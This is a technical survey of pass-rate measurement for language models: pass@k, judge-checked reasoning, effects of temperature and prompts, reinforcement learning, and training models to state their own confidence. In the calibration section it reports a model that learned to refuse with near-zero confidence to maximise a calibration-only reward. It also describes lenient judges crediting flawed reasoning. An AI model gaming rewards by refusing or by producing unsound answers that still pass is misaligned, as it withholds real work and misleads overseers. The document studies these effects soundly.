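A model that guesses at random on a five-option question gets at least two of eight attempts right half the time, and P(solvable) is then at least 0.74. Averaged over all possible results, P(solvable) is 0.58. More attempts barely lower this average, because the guesser's true pass rate of 20% is exactly at the threshold. The average is still 0.54 with 32 attempts, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of attempts grows.

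More attempts help when the model scores below chance. At a true pass rate of 0.05, the average P(solvable) falls from 0.25 with eight attempts to 0.04 with 32, which may be why larger groups of attempts improved reasoning more. The method is therefore much better at discounting questions where the model usually picks a tempting wrong option than questions where it guesses at random. It may also discount useful attempts, since a rare correct answer sometimes comes from valid reasoning.

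Models rarely guess uniformly. A model that always chooses option C has a pass rate of 1 on every question whose answer is C, so P(solvable) is almost 1 for those questions even though the model has solved none of them. A model can also infer the answer from the wrong options. Schumann and Riezler point out that if the wrong years for a photograph are drawn evenly from both sides of the right one, a model can learn to choose the middle year. With two wrong options, the middle year is right about half the time, not the assumed one in three. They avoided this by shifting the range at random before drawing the wrong years.

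All the figures for sound reasoning also depend on the judge's accuracy. GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels on 97% of 200 solutions to school-level problems. Schumann and Riezler also replaced one number in each of 159 reference solutions that GPT-4.1 had approved, and it detected 154 of the changes.

GPT-4.1's grades sometimes differed from those of human markers because their standards differed. In one problem, a hurdler who takes 40 seconds becomes 10% faster, and the reference answer for the new time is 36 seconds. Human markers accepted a solution that took 10% off the time. GPT-4.1 correctly rejected it, because a 10% higher speed gives 36.4 seconds. GPT-4.1 was less strict about photographs. It approved an explanation that dated a rugby match to "around 1961" because the clothing matched the 1950s and 1960s, although 1953 was also an option and fit the same evidence.

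### Counting only attempts with sound reasoning

For questions without fixed options, there is usually no known chance level to subtract. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed having a judge model check the reasoning instead, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is named after chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the unbiased pass@k formula but counts only the D attempts with both a correct answer and approved reasoning:

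CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K)

In the running example, the estimated pass@4 is 0.786, but CoT-Pass@4 is 0.5 if the judge approves the reasoning of only one of the two correct attempts.

Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The original model caught up on ordinary pass@K as K grew, a pattern others had taken as evidence that training adds no new abilities. But the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every K up to 1,024. The difference was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on a third, which has many physics problems.

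They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest reach it 20% of the time. The pass rate is 0.41. Subtracting it from each reward, without any further division, gives an average advantage of +0.49 for sound attempts and −0.21 for unsound ones. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, as it does whenever sound reasoning is more likely to produce the right answer. But about a third of the correct attempts are unsound, and each gets the same positive advantage as a correct attempt with sound reasoning. In their training run, the pass rate on many of the easier questions approached 1 while a substantial share of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

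The measure's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges, including R1-distill, which Wen and colleagues had used. They took 720 solutions with correct answers and damaged them in four different ways. The table shows how often each judge approved the damaged solutions.

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
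| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 mostly rejected wrong final answers, but did so less often when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. They seem to have mainly checked whether the answer matched the reasoning.

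GPT-4.1 did much better with changed numbers, probably in part because the material was easier. Schumann and Riezler put random numbers into short reference solutions, whereas Taşaltı and colleagues made small changes to solutions that were typically thousands of tokens long. They also didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, so a lenient reader might reasonably have treated some of the changes as slips.

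Other tests have found similar leniency. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that omits a rule it needs. A formal checker rejected the proof, but model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. In *C2-Faith* (2026), the wrong steps that a judge accepted were more likely than those it caught to use procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", and less likely to contain concrete mathematical expressions.

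The judge lowers the score much less for newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues found that pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. A question loses credit only if the judge rejects *every* attempt with a correct answer, and the newer models typically produce dozens of these. Judges' errors can therefore accumulate over many attempts, just as graders' errors can. If a judge independently approves 10% of flawed solutions, a question with 20 attempts that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning still gets credit 88% of the time.

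A judge can also lower the score by running out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. This could explain up to 93% of the 5.7-point gap that one judge produced for the Qwen3.5 models. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone using such a measure publish how the judge responds to deliberately damaged solutions, and report ordinary pass@k alongside the measure at more than one token limit.

Researchers still use the measure. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) applies it to 50 hard problems with 192 attempts each, and checks its judge against a second one. According to the second judge, the untrained model soundly solved 5 problems without its thinking mode and 25 with it, while a trained version with thinking solved 30. The main ordering was the same under both judges, which is reassuring, but two judges would also agree if both relied on the final answer.

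Cover@τ, the share of questions with a pass rate of at least τ, limits the effect of luck without a judge. Dragoi and colleagues found that, on probability problems unlike those used in training, an untrained model solved more problems than the trained ones at large k, but the share it solved fell sharply once they required a pass rate of just 0.025. A threshold above the chance level excludes most questions solved only by blind guessing, but it still counts those that a flawed method reliably gets right.

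## How the pass rate changes with sampling conditions and further training

A model's pass rate on a question can change with the wording of the question, the temperature, the token limit, the tools available and the way the attempts are organised. Training changes it too, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes new questions solvable or only raises the pass rates of questions the model could already solve.

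### Nearly identical questions with different pass rates

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of elementary questions. The four versions in each family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model attempted each version six times, without tools.

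The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. A stricter score is the probability that all 16 attempts succeed, four at each of the four versions. The same five models averaged 86% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The family's score is the product of the unbiased pass^4 estimates for its four versions. If five of a version's six attempts are correct, its estimate is 5/15, or 1/3, so one wrong answer among the family's 24 attempts lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

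The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its failures were spread at random, it would get all 16 attempts right only 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its failures were on the same few versions, which it nearly always got wrong.

A model's failure on one version is weak evidence that it will fail the other three. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures in only one version. In one family about spatial reasoning, the 18 models together failed 78 of 108 attempts at one version (a 28% pass rate) but only 11 of 324 at the other three (a 97% pass rate).

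Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and versions that at least one of several mostly older models had failed. The test therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and the 86% figure doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on everyday questions. There is also no equivalent human score, because each person answered a question only once. People answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly, and someone with that accuracy whose mistakes were random would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time.

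General advice in the prompt can also change the pass rate a little. Labiad and colleagues gave their 32-billion-parameter model advice such as "break the problem into smaller, simpler subproblems" on the 1,000 problems it had failed 128 times. Its single-attempt pass rate rose from 0.23% to 0.32%, and its pass@128 from 19.0% to 22.6%. Hints that their trained hint-writer wrote for each problem raised the single-attempt rate to 2.18%. Hints written for a different problem worked about as well as the general advice, with a pass@128 of 23.9%. On a second set of hard problems, the general advice made no measurable difference.

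### Reasoning length, output limits and tools

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they write before answering. When Kelly and colleagues lowered it from high to low for Gemini 4 Carbon, the effect depended heavily on the type of question:

| Gemini 4 Carbon, all 16 attempts correct | low effort | high effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 63.1% | 80.5% |
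| Mathematical and rule-following questions | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Visual questions | 66.8% | 69.9% |

The 16-attempt score magnifies small changes in the single-attempt success rate. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the drop from 97.5% to 55.1% would correspond to a single-attempt drop from 99.8% to 96.3%. Switching off reasoning had a larger effect on a smaller model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose 16-attempt score fell from 44.7% to 8.0%. Low reasoning effort recovered 78% of that difference.

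A token limit can cut off an attempt before the answer, so a model fails a question it could have solved. Claude Haiku 5.5 hit its output limit in 2.0% of attempts, spread over 14.7% of the families. The provider's safety filter blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts before it answered, which lowered its 16-attempt score from 67.4% to 63.0%. A pass rate counts all these attempts as failures, even though the model may have known the answer.

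Tools help most when they reveal the kind of mistake a model tends to make. In the circuit-design study by Liu and colleagues, models wrote code without access to a compiler. Gemini 3 Pro passed 64.4% of its attempts, and another 29.3% failed because of syntax errors, which a compiler would have reported. Fixing those errors could raise its pass rate to at most 93.7%, but the gain would probably be smaller because code that compiles can still describe the wrong circuit. When training reduced another model's compilation errors by 10.8 points, its pass rate rose by 7.3 points.

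### Temperature

If a model gives each possible next token i a probability qᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability becomes

qᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of qⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j)

Lowering the sampling temperature raises the pass rate when the model's most likely choices are right and lowers it when the solution needs an unlikely one. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and at each one the model chooses between a right token with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. All 20 choices are right 12% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises the right token's probability to 0.975 and the pass rate to 60%. But if the solution depends on one step where the right token has a probability of only 0.1, the same change lowers that probability to 0.025, and the pass rate falls from 10% to 2.5%.

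A related setting, top-p, limits sampling to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability. With top-p at 0.5, the model in the second example could never produce the right token, so its pass rate would be zero.

These settings can decide the result of an experiment. An earlier method called GuidedSampling, which also gives a model hints, had seemed to beat plain repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5. Labiad and colleagues repeated the comparison at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, using 25 combinations of model sizes. The hints lowered pass@50 in 24 of the 25 combinations, by up to 2.2 points. Most of the hints' apparent benefit had come from a setting that kept the unaided model from trying different approaches.

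### Spreading the same attempts over several prompts

How attempts are organised can change the chance of at least one success without changing the average pass rate. Suppose one hint gives a problem a pass rate of 0.05 and another gives it a pass rate of 0, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing one hint at random and using it for all 128 attempts solves the problem about half the time. Using each hint for 64 attempts solves it 96% of the time. The average pass rate is 2.5% under either plan.

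Labiad and colleagues measured the same effect on their hard problems. With 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 22.7% of the problems when every attempt used the same hint, and 39.8% when the attempts were divided among ten hints. The single-attempt pass rate stayed between 2.15% and 2.44%. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ doesn't apply to the divided attempts, because they don't all have the same p.

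### Why more attempts do not correct an unsuitable setting

A confidence interval covers only the random error in measuring p under the conditions of the test. If p* is the pass rate under the conditions that matter, the average squared error of p̂ as an estimate of p* is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − p*)²

More attempts reduce the random error in an estimated pass rate but not the error caused by the sampling settings. Suppose a short token limit lowers a question's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.1. With eight attempts under that limit, the estimate typically differs from 0.5 by 41 percentage points. With 800 attempts, the typical error is still 40 points, but the 95% margin has shrunk to about 2 points, so the estimate is precise but still far from 0.5. Dividing the attempts among several plausible settings would at least show that the setting matters.

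Unsuitable settings lower the pass rate more often than they raise it, although a prompt that gives away part of the answer raises it. A model may also give worse answers than it could, so a low pass rate is weaker evidence about its ability than a high one.

### The case that training only raises existing pass rates

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual questions. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics and science test, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. In one training run, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 fell, so the model could solve a narrower range of problems as training went on.

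They also checked how much probability the original model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that the original model could already have produced them. They concluded that training makes correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones. But models that learned by imitating a stronger model did solve additional problems.

Luck can't easily explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. For the AIME competition, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that each model rarely solved. The original model reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on five of six such problems, and the trained model did so on four of six.

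Wu and colleagues counted which questions each model solved instead of comparing averages. Their main example is ProRL, an unusually long reinforcement-learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They gave the original and trained models equal numbers of attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 per question depending on the test. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the model before training never solved, but failed on every attempt at 175 that the earlier model did solve.

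Some questions with very low pass rates are gained or lost by chance, but chance alone would make gains and losses about equal, and 48 gains against 175 losses is much too lopsided. The evidence is weaker for some larger models. A 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

One informative comparison used two versions of the same Qwen2.5 model, both trained on the same 103,000 mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate written solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning. On the Minerva test, the reinforcement learning version solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the imitation version. With 256 attempts, the imitation version solved more, 66.9% compared with 55.2%. Imitation maintained or increased the number of solved problems on all six tests, while reinforcement learning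 reduced it on four. The reduction therefore came from the training method and not just from the choice of problems.

### The case that training makes new questions solvable

Some ProRL results also support the opposite view. Wu and colleagues found that the first version of ProRL outperformed the original model on three kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring, even at the largest number of attempts. The second version solved 48 questions that the original model did not, 39 of them outside mathematics. The original model may have already learned most of the mathematics it was tested on, leaving less room for improvement.

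The effect of training on pass@k seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the training questions. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two sets of about 4,000 problems. The easy set contained problems the model had solved seven or eight times in eight attempts, and the hard set contained those it had solved at most once. Training on the easy problems lowered pass@k at large k, while training on the hard ones raised it but took much longer.

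To speed up learning on hard problems, they added the first half of a written solution to each question. After progress levelled off, they cut the hint to a quarter of the solution and continued training. If a model gets each half of a solution right one time in a hundred, it solves the whole problem one time in 10,000, and a group of 16 attempts has a 0.16% chance of containing a success. Supplying the first half raises that chance to 15%.

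The trained model also did better on questions without hints. Its single-attempt score rose from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 and from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025. It outperformed a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning at every k tested. But the partial solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so some of the improvement may come from DeepSeek-R1's knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that a model can make the same progress from its own attempts alone.

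The cleanest test comes from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) (2025). They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They first trained the models on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out nearly all lucky successes.

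On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model could already solve. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not produce this gain.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the stories, for example from a zoo to a school. Reinforcement learning could not teach the models to solve problems in the new setting if that setting had made up 0.1% or less of the earlier training data. When it had made up 1%, the models learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations, even though the earlier data had included only the simplest problems in that setting.

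These results make the two positions compatible. Yue and colleagues mostly tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which are common in the data used to train language models before reinforcement learning. The gains at large k appear on less familiar problems or when the training questions are near the limit of the model's ability. However, models with 100 million parameters are very small, and the same boundaries may not hold for large ones. Model size may also matter. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter original model caught up with its trained version on AIME, but a 32-billion-parameter one never did.

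### What a limited number of attempts leaves open

A gain at small k is hard to interpret. In the circuit-design study, Liu and colleagues found that the number of problems one of their models solved within ten attempts rose after training from 122 of 156 (78.2%) to 131 (84.0%). Training may have made nine more problems solvable, or it may have raised the pass rate on problems the model could already solve. If a problem's pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.2, for example, the chance of solving it within ten attempts rises from 40% to 89%.

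The temperature in these tests was only 0.2, which makes unusual solutions even less likely to appear in ten attempts. Much of the improvement came from fewer syntax errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that training strengthened existing skills and did not create new understanding of hardware.

Using more attempts changes where the problem appears but doesn't remove it. For example, a model might have a pass rate of 0.1 on every question in a test, and training might raise the rate to 0.9 on 80% of the questions but lower it to 0.0001 on the other 20%.

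| Attempts per question | solved before training | solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 72% |
| 10 | 65% | 80% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 80% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Training appears to increase the number of solvable questions when each question is attempted ten times, to reduce it at 100 attempts, and to have no effect at 100,000.

Since failures never prove that a pass rate is zero, neither side can show that training made an impossible question possible, or the reverse. Even if the original model fails 8,192 times and the trained model succeeds, training may only have raised a pass rate that was already above zero, possibly as high as 0.037%. Some of the original model's rare successes may also be lucky guesses. The evidence can show only that training raised or lowered the chance of success within a stated number of attempts.

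Yue and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6, but a different temperature might suit the trained model better, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Raising the temperature may not be enough to restore the variety lost in training, however. In some of the models that Wu and colleagues studied, training made token choices more varied on average but final answers more alike.

For someone deciding whether to use a trained model, the number of attempts they can make matters more than this dispute. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles in one attempt, compared with 12% for the original model, although both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. Training therefore brought a large practical improvement, even if it made no puzzle newly solvable.

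### Why pass rates go out of date

Each training update changes the model, so an old pass rate can be too high or too low, even for a question not used in training.

An average can hide most of this movement. In the circuit-design study, Liu and colleagues classified each problem by the most common result of ten attempts, such as a syntax error or a pass. After training, this result was better on 46 problems and worse on 34. On 13 problems, the most common result had been a pass, but all ten attempts failed after training. The number of problems solved at least once still rose by nine, so the trained model must have solved at least 22 problems on which all ten attempts had failed before.

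Another model in the study was much more stable. It had already been through reinforcement learning on general subjects, and after training on circuit design, its pass rate rose on 19 problems and fell on only two. The average pass rate rose by a similar amount in both models (6.0 points in this one and 7.3 in the other), so you couldn't tell from the average how many of the old measurements had become wrong.

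Progress can also reverse during training. Wu and colleagues found that a model could solve more problems from AIME 2025 and Minerva partway through training than at the start, but fewer by the end, so a measurement taken halfway would have been misleading about the final model.

Pass rates used to choose training questions also go out of date as the model improves. A problem that was too hard may become useful, and a useful one may become too easy. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the problems again from time to time. Li and colleagues did so when they shortened their hints, because that had also changed the pass rates. But eight attempts at each of Li and colleagues' 26,000 candidate problems would take 208,000 answers, far too many to repeat after every update.

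A pass rate can become outdated even if you never train the model, because a provider can replace the model behind a name. Kelly and colleagues left out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash before they ran their final tests.

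## Training a model to state its own chance of success

Measuring a pass rate takes many attempts and a grader, and someone who asks a model a single question usually has neither. Both are available during training, so researchers can use the observed pass rate as a label. The model attempts a question several times, then learns to state a confidence close to the fraction of attempts it got right. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write this number before anything else. On mathematics problems, stating the confidence took about 10 tokens, while estimating it from the agreement among repeated attempts took about 9,500.

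### From a separate output to a written number

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added an output to a language model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction correct as the label. On new trivia questions, the predictions of their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, matched its pass rates well. The predictions also changed with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of success. It predicted 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

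A model trained to predict its own success might only learn which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. Model A's average prediction was 46% on questions that only A answered correctly and 41% on questions that only model B answered correctly. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only B answered correctly and 41% on those that only A did. The predictions therefore contained some information about the particular model, but not much. The training labels also include luck, since a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would have a pass rate of about 75% if it picked at random.

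Most newer methods have the model write its confidence in its response and train it with reinforcement learning. GRPO already samples and grades a group of attempts for each question, so the confidence labels require no extra sampling or grading.

Three measures recur in the results. *Calibration error* is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged across bins of answers grouped by stated confidence. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence doesn't separate them. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5.

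### The question's chance and the answer's chance

Before a model starts reasoning, it can only estimate p, the chance that a new attempt will succeed. After it has written a solution, it can estimate whether that particular answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that the label for the first estimate should be the group's pass rate for the question, and the label for the second should be the attempt's own outcome.

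In the running example, with two correct attempts in eight, the possible labels are:

| Attempt | own outcome | group average | half of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| each of the 2 correct | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| each of the 6 wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Using the group average as the training target gives correct and wrong attempts the same target confidence. That makes sense if the model states its confidence before reasoning, when nothing distinguishes the attempts, but not if it does so afterwards. Suppose a quarter of the attempts end with a check that confirms the answer, and 70% of those are correct, compared with 10% of the rest. The pass rate is then 0.25. The right confidence after answering is 0.7 for attempts with such a check and 0.1 for the rest, which gives an average squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.19 for always stating 0.25.

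A model trained on group averages would learn very little of this difference. An attempt's own outcome makes up only an eighth of its group's average, so over many groups the average labels for the two kinds of attempt are 0.31 and 0.23. The mixed label in the last column keeps more of the difference, but even a model that recognises its correct answers perfectly would be trained to state only 0.625 for them.

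### Squared error and absolute error

Suppose the model states a confidence q before it reasons. If the label is the attempt's own outcome c, the expected squared error is

E(q − c)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If the label is the average of a group of G attempts, it is

E(q − p̂)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/G

The last term doesn't depend on q for either label, so the best confidence is q = p for both. Using the group average only makes the label less noisy. At p = 0.25 with eight attempts, the label's standard deviation falls from 0.43 to 0.15.

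Noise in the labels matters in reinforcement learning because the model may state a different number in each attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and that one successful attempt states 0.9 while one failed attempt states 0.25. If each number is scored against its own attempt's outcome, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.06, so training favours the worse estimate. If both are scored against the group average of 0.25, the errors are 0.42 and 0. The two labels are equivalent if all eight attempts state the same number and training differentiates the squared error directly, because the eight single-outcome gradients then average to the group-average gradient.

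When a model states its confidence after answering, training on single outcomes leads it to state the probability that this particular answer is right. In the example with the check, that probability is 0.7 or 0.1.

Absolute error behaves differently. With single outcomes, its expected value is

E|q − c| = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

If a model is penalized by the absolute difference between its stated confidence q and the result of a single attempt (1 for success, 0 for failure), its expected error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, where p is its true chance of success. This is linear in q, so the error is lowest at q = 0 when p is below 0.5 and at q = 1 when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.25, stating 0.25 gives an expected error of 0.375, while stating 0 gives 0.25. If the penalty instead compares q with p̂, the fraction of G attempts that succeed, the best confidence is the median of p̂, which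 is always within 1/G of p.

| True pass rate p | best q, squared error, either label | best q, absolute error, own outcome | best q, absolute error, average of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

Using group averages removes most of the model's incentive to move its stated confidence towards 0 or 1, but not all of it. With groups of eight, a stated confidence of 0 still earns the highest expected reward for any pass rate below 8.3%.

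In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) use absolute error with the half-and-half label. Their proof that training brings the model's confidence to the true pass rate, p, assumes a score that is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Absolute error doesn't have this property. If p is 0.25 and the model can't tell its correct attempts from its wrong ones, its best confidence under their reward is 0.125. They also prove that group averages make the updates less noisy. That conclusion is correct, but the proof treats the group average as exactly p, so it understates the remaining noise.

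### Getting the label to reach the number

A model trained by reinforcement learning to state its confidence samples the number like any other text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains that the sampled number can't be differentiated, so the label affects training only through a reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the training relies on confidence values the current model produces. For example, a reward can't reinforce a confidence of 0.25 if the model never writes it.

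Group averages make this worse. If all eight attempts in the running example state 0.8 before reasoning, each has a squared error of 0.30. Their confidence rewards are identical, so every advantage from those rewards is zero and the model stays overconfident by 55 percentage points. When Finlay and colleagues combined this reward with the others from the start, the model's early confidence collapsed to a few values and did not recover. They solved the problem by first training on the early confidence alone, for 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of 500 with a 30-billion-parameter model.

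Another solution is to directly train the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of confidence tokens. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with a version of the Brier score computed from those probabilities. Every possible confidence value then receives a training signal, including values the model would not have sampled.

### Why correctness has to stay in the reward

A model rewarded only for calibration can earn a high reward by failing and stating a low confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues first trained a model with a reward for correct answers, then continued training with only the confidence reward. Its responses became much shorter. When asked to find x so that two vectors are parallel, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. If the model refuses on every attempt, its pass rate is zero, so this confidence is almost perfect.

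Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding the two rewards together. Their method, RLCR, has the model state its confidence after answering and scores it against that attempt's own outcome:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is again highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The proof requires a score with a limited penalty, which the logarithmic score does not have. With that score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

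Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. RLCR had a calibration error of 3 points, compared with 37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 26 points to 10 with almost no change in accuracy.

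Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which averaged 60.4% accuracy over five mathematics tests with ordinary GRPO and 56.5% with RLCR. But when they asked the GRPO model to state a confidence as well, its accuracy fell to 57.4%. Most of the difference may therefore come from asking for a confidence rather than from the calibration reward.

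Their own method computes separate advantages for the reasoning and the confidence, so each reward affects only its own tokens. Removing this separation lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and doubled the calibration error. In a similar comparison by Li, Wu and colleagues, applying both rewards to the whole response gave better accuracy and calibration on mathematics than separating them, but worse calibration on programming, which was not part of the training.

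### Group averages and single outcomes compared

Ma and colleagues also varied the label, using groups of eight attempts and a confidence stated after the answer:

| Share of the group average in the label | accuracy | calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (own outcome only) | 58.7% | 13.8 points |
| 25% | 59.4% | 13.0 points |
| 50% | 60.8% | 12.8 points |
| 75% | 61.1% | 16.7 points |
| 100% | 60.5% | 20.9 points |

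The group average alone gave the worst calibration, as one would expect for confidence in a particular answer. Its calibration error was only 3.8 points on MATH-500, the easiest test, but 43.3 on AIME 2025. The two AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

Training on single outcomes with absolute error worked better than the theory suggests, giving almost the same calibration error as RLCR (13.9 points), which uses squared error. Ma and colleagues also found that RLCR's stated confidences clustered near the extremes, which squared error should not cause. The theory describes the result of long training, but these models had only about 120 updates.

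Finlay and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training every version with squared error and the same algorithm on mathematics problems with numerical answers. When the 7-billion-parameter model stated its confidence after answering, the calibration error was 9.2 points if the training label was the attempt's own outcome, 7.9 if it was the group average, and 5.9 if it was an equal mixture of the two. Their own model stated its confidence twice. The label was the group average for the confidence stated before reasoning, and the attempt's own outcome for the one stated after answering. The second confidence had a calibration error of 2.8 points. The model's accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training.

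With the 30-billion-parameter model, the differences nearly disappeared, and all the trained versions had errors between 2.2 and 3.9 points. The version that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an error of only 2.3 points, but its AUROC was 0.51, so it had learned little more than its average accuracy.

They swapped the two labels to test whether the choice mattered, using single outcomes for the confidence stated before reasoning and group averages for the confidence stated after answering. The table gives the calibration error of the second confidence, in points.

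| Test | 7B, swapped | 7B, matched | 30B, swapped | 30B, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, as in training | 2.4 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 12.3 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 12.8 | 8.2 | 25.6 | 11.1 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 52.9 | 29.6 | 53.6 | 39.9 |

The models did better with matched labels on every new kind of question. On the familiar mathematics, the smaller model did slightly better with swapped labels. Finlay and colleagues used those same mathematics questions to choose which version of each model to test, so the results in the other three rows are more trustworthy.

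Even with matched labels, the answer changed the stated confidence only a little. On the new kinds of question, the smaller model's stated confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points after a correct answer and fell by 3.6 after a wrong one.

### Confidence that follows the evidence

A question's pass rate also depends on what the model has been given to read. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, paired medical cases and multi-step factual questions with different subsets of the available evidence. For each pairing, they sampled ten answers from a frozen model, then trained a copy of it to predict, before answering, the fraction that were correct. The copy's confidence was the probability it gave to a token meaning "answer now" rather than one meaning "seek more information".

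One case was a newborn with a blocked bowel. Given only the history and an X-ray, the fixed model named the right disease in four of ten answers. Adding a biopsy raised this to ten of ten. Before training, the stated confidence was 99% without the biopsy and 100% with it. After training, it was 51% and 97%. On factual questions that required linking three paragraphs, the pass rate was 6% with only the first two. Training lowered the stated confidence on these from 71% to 16%.

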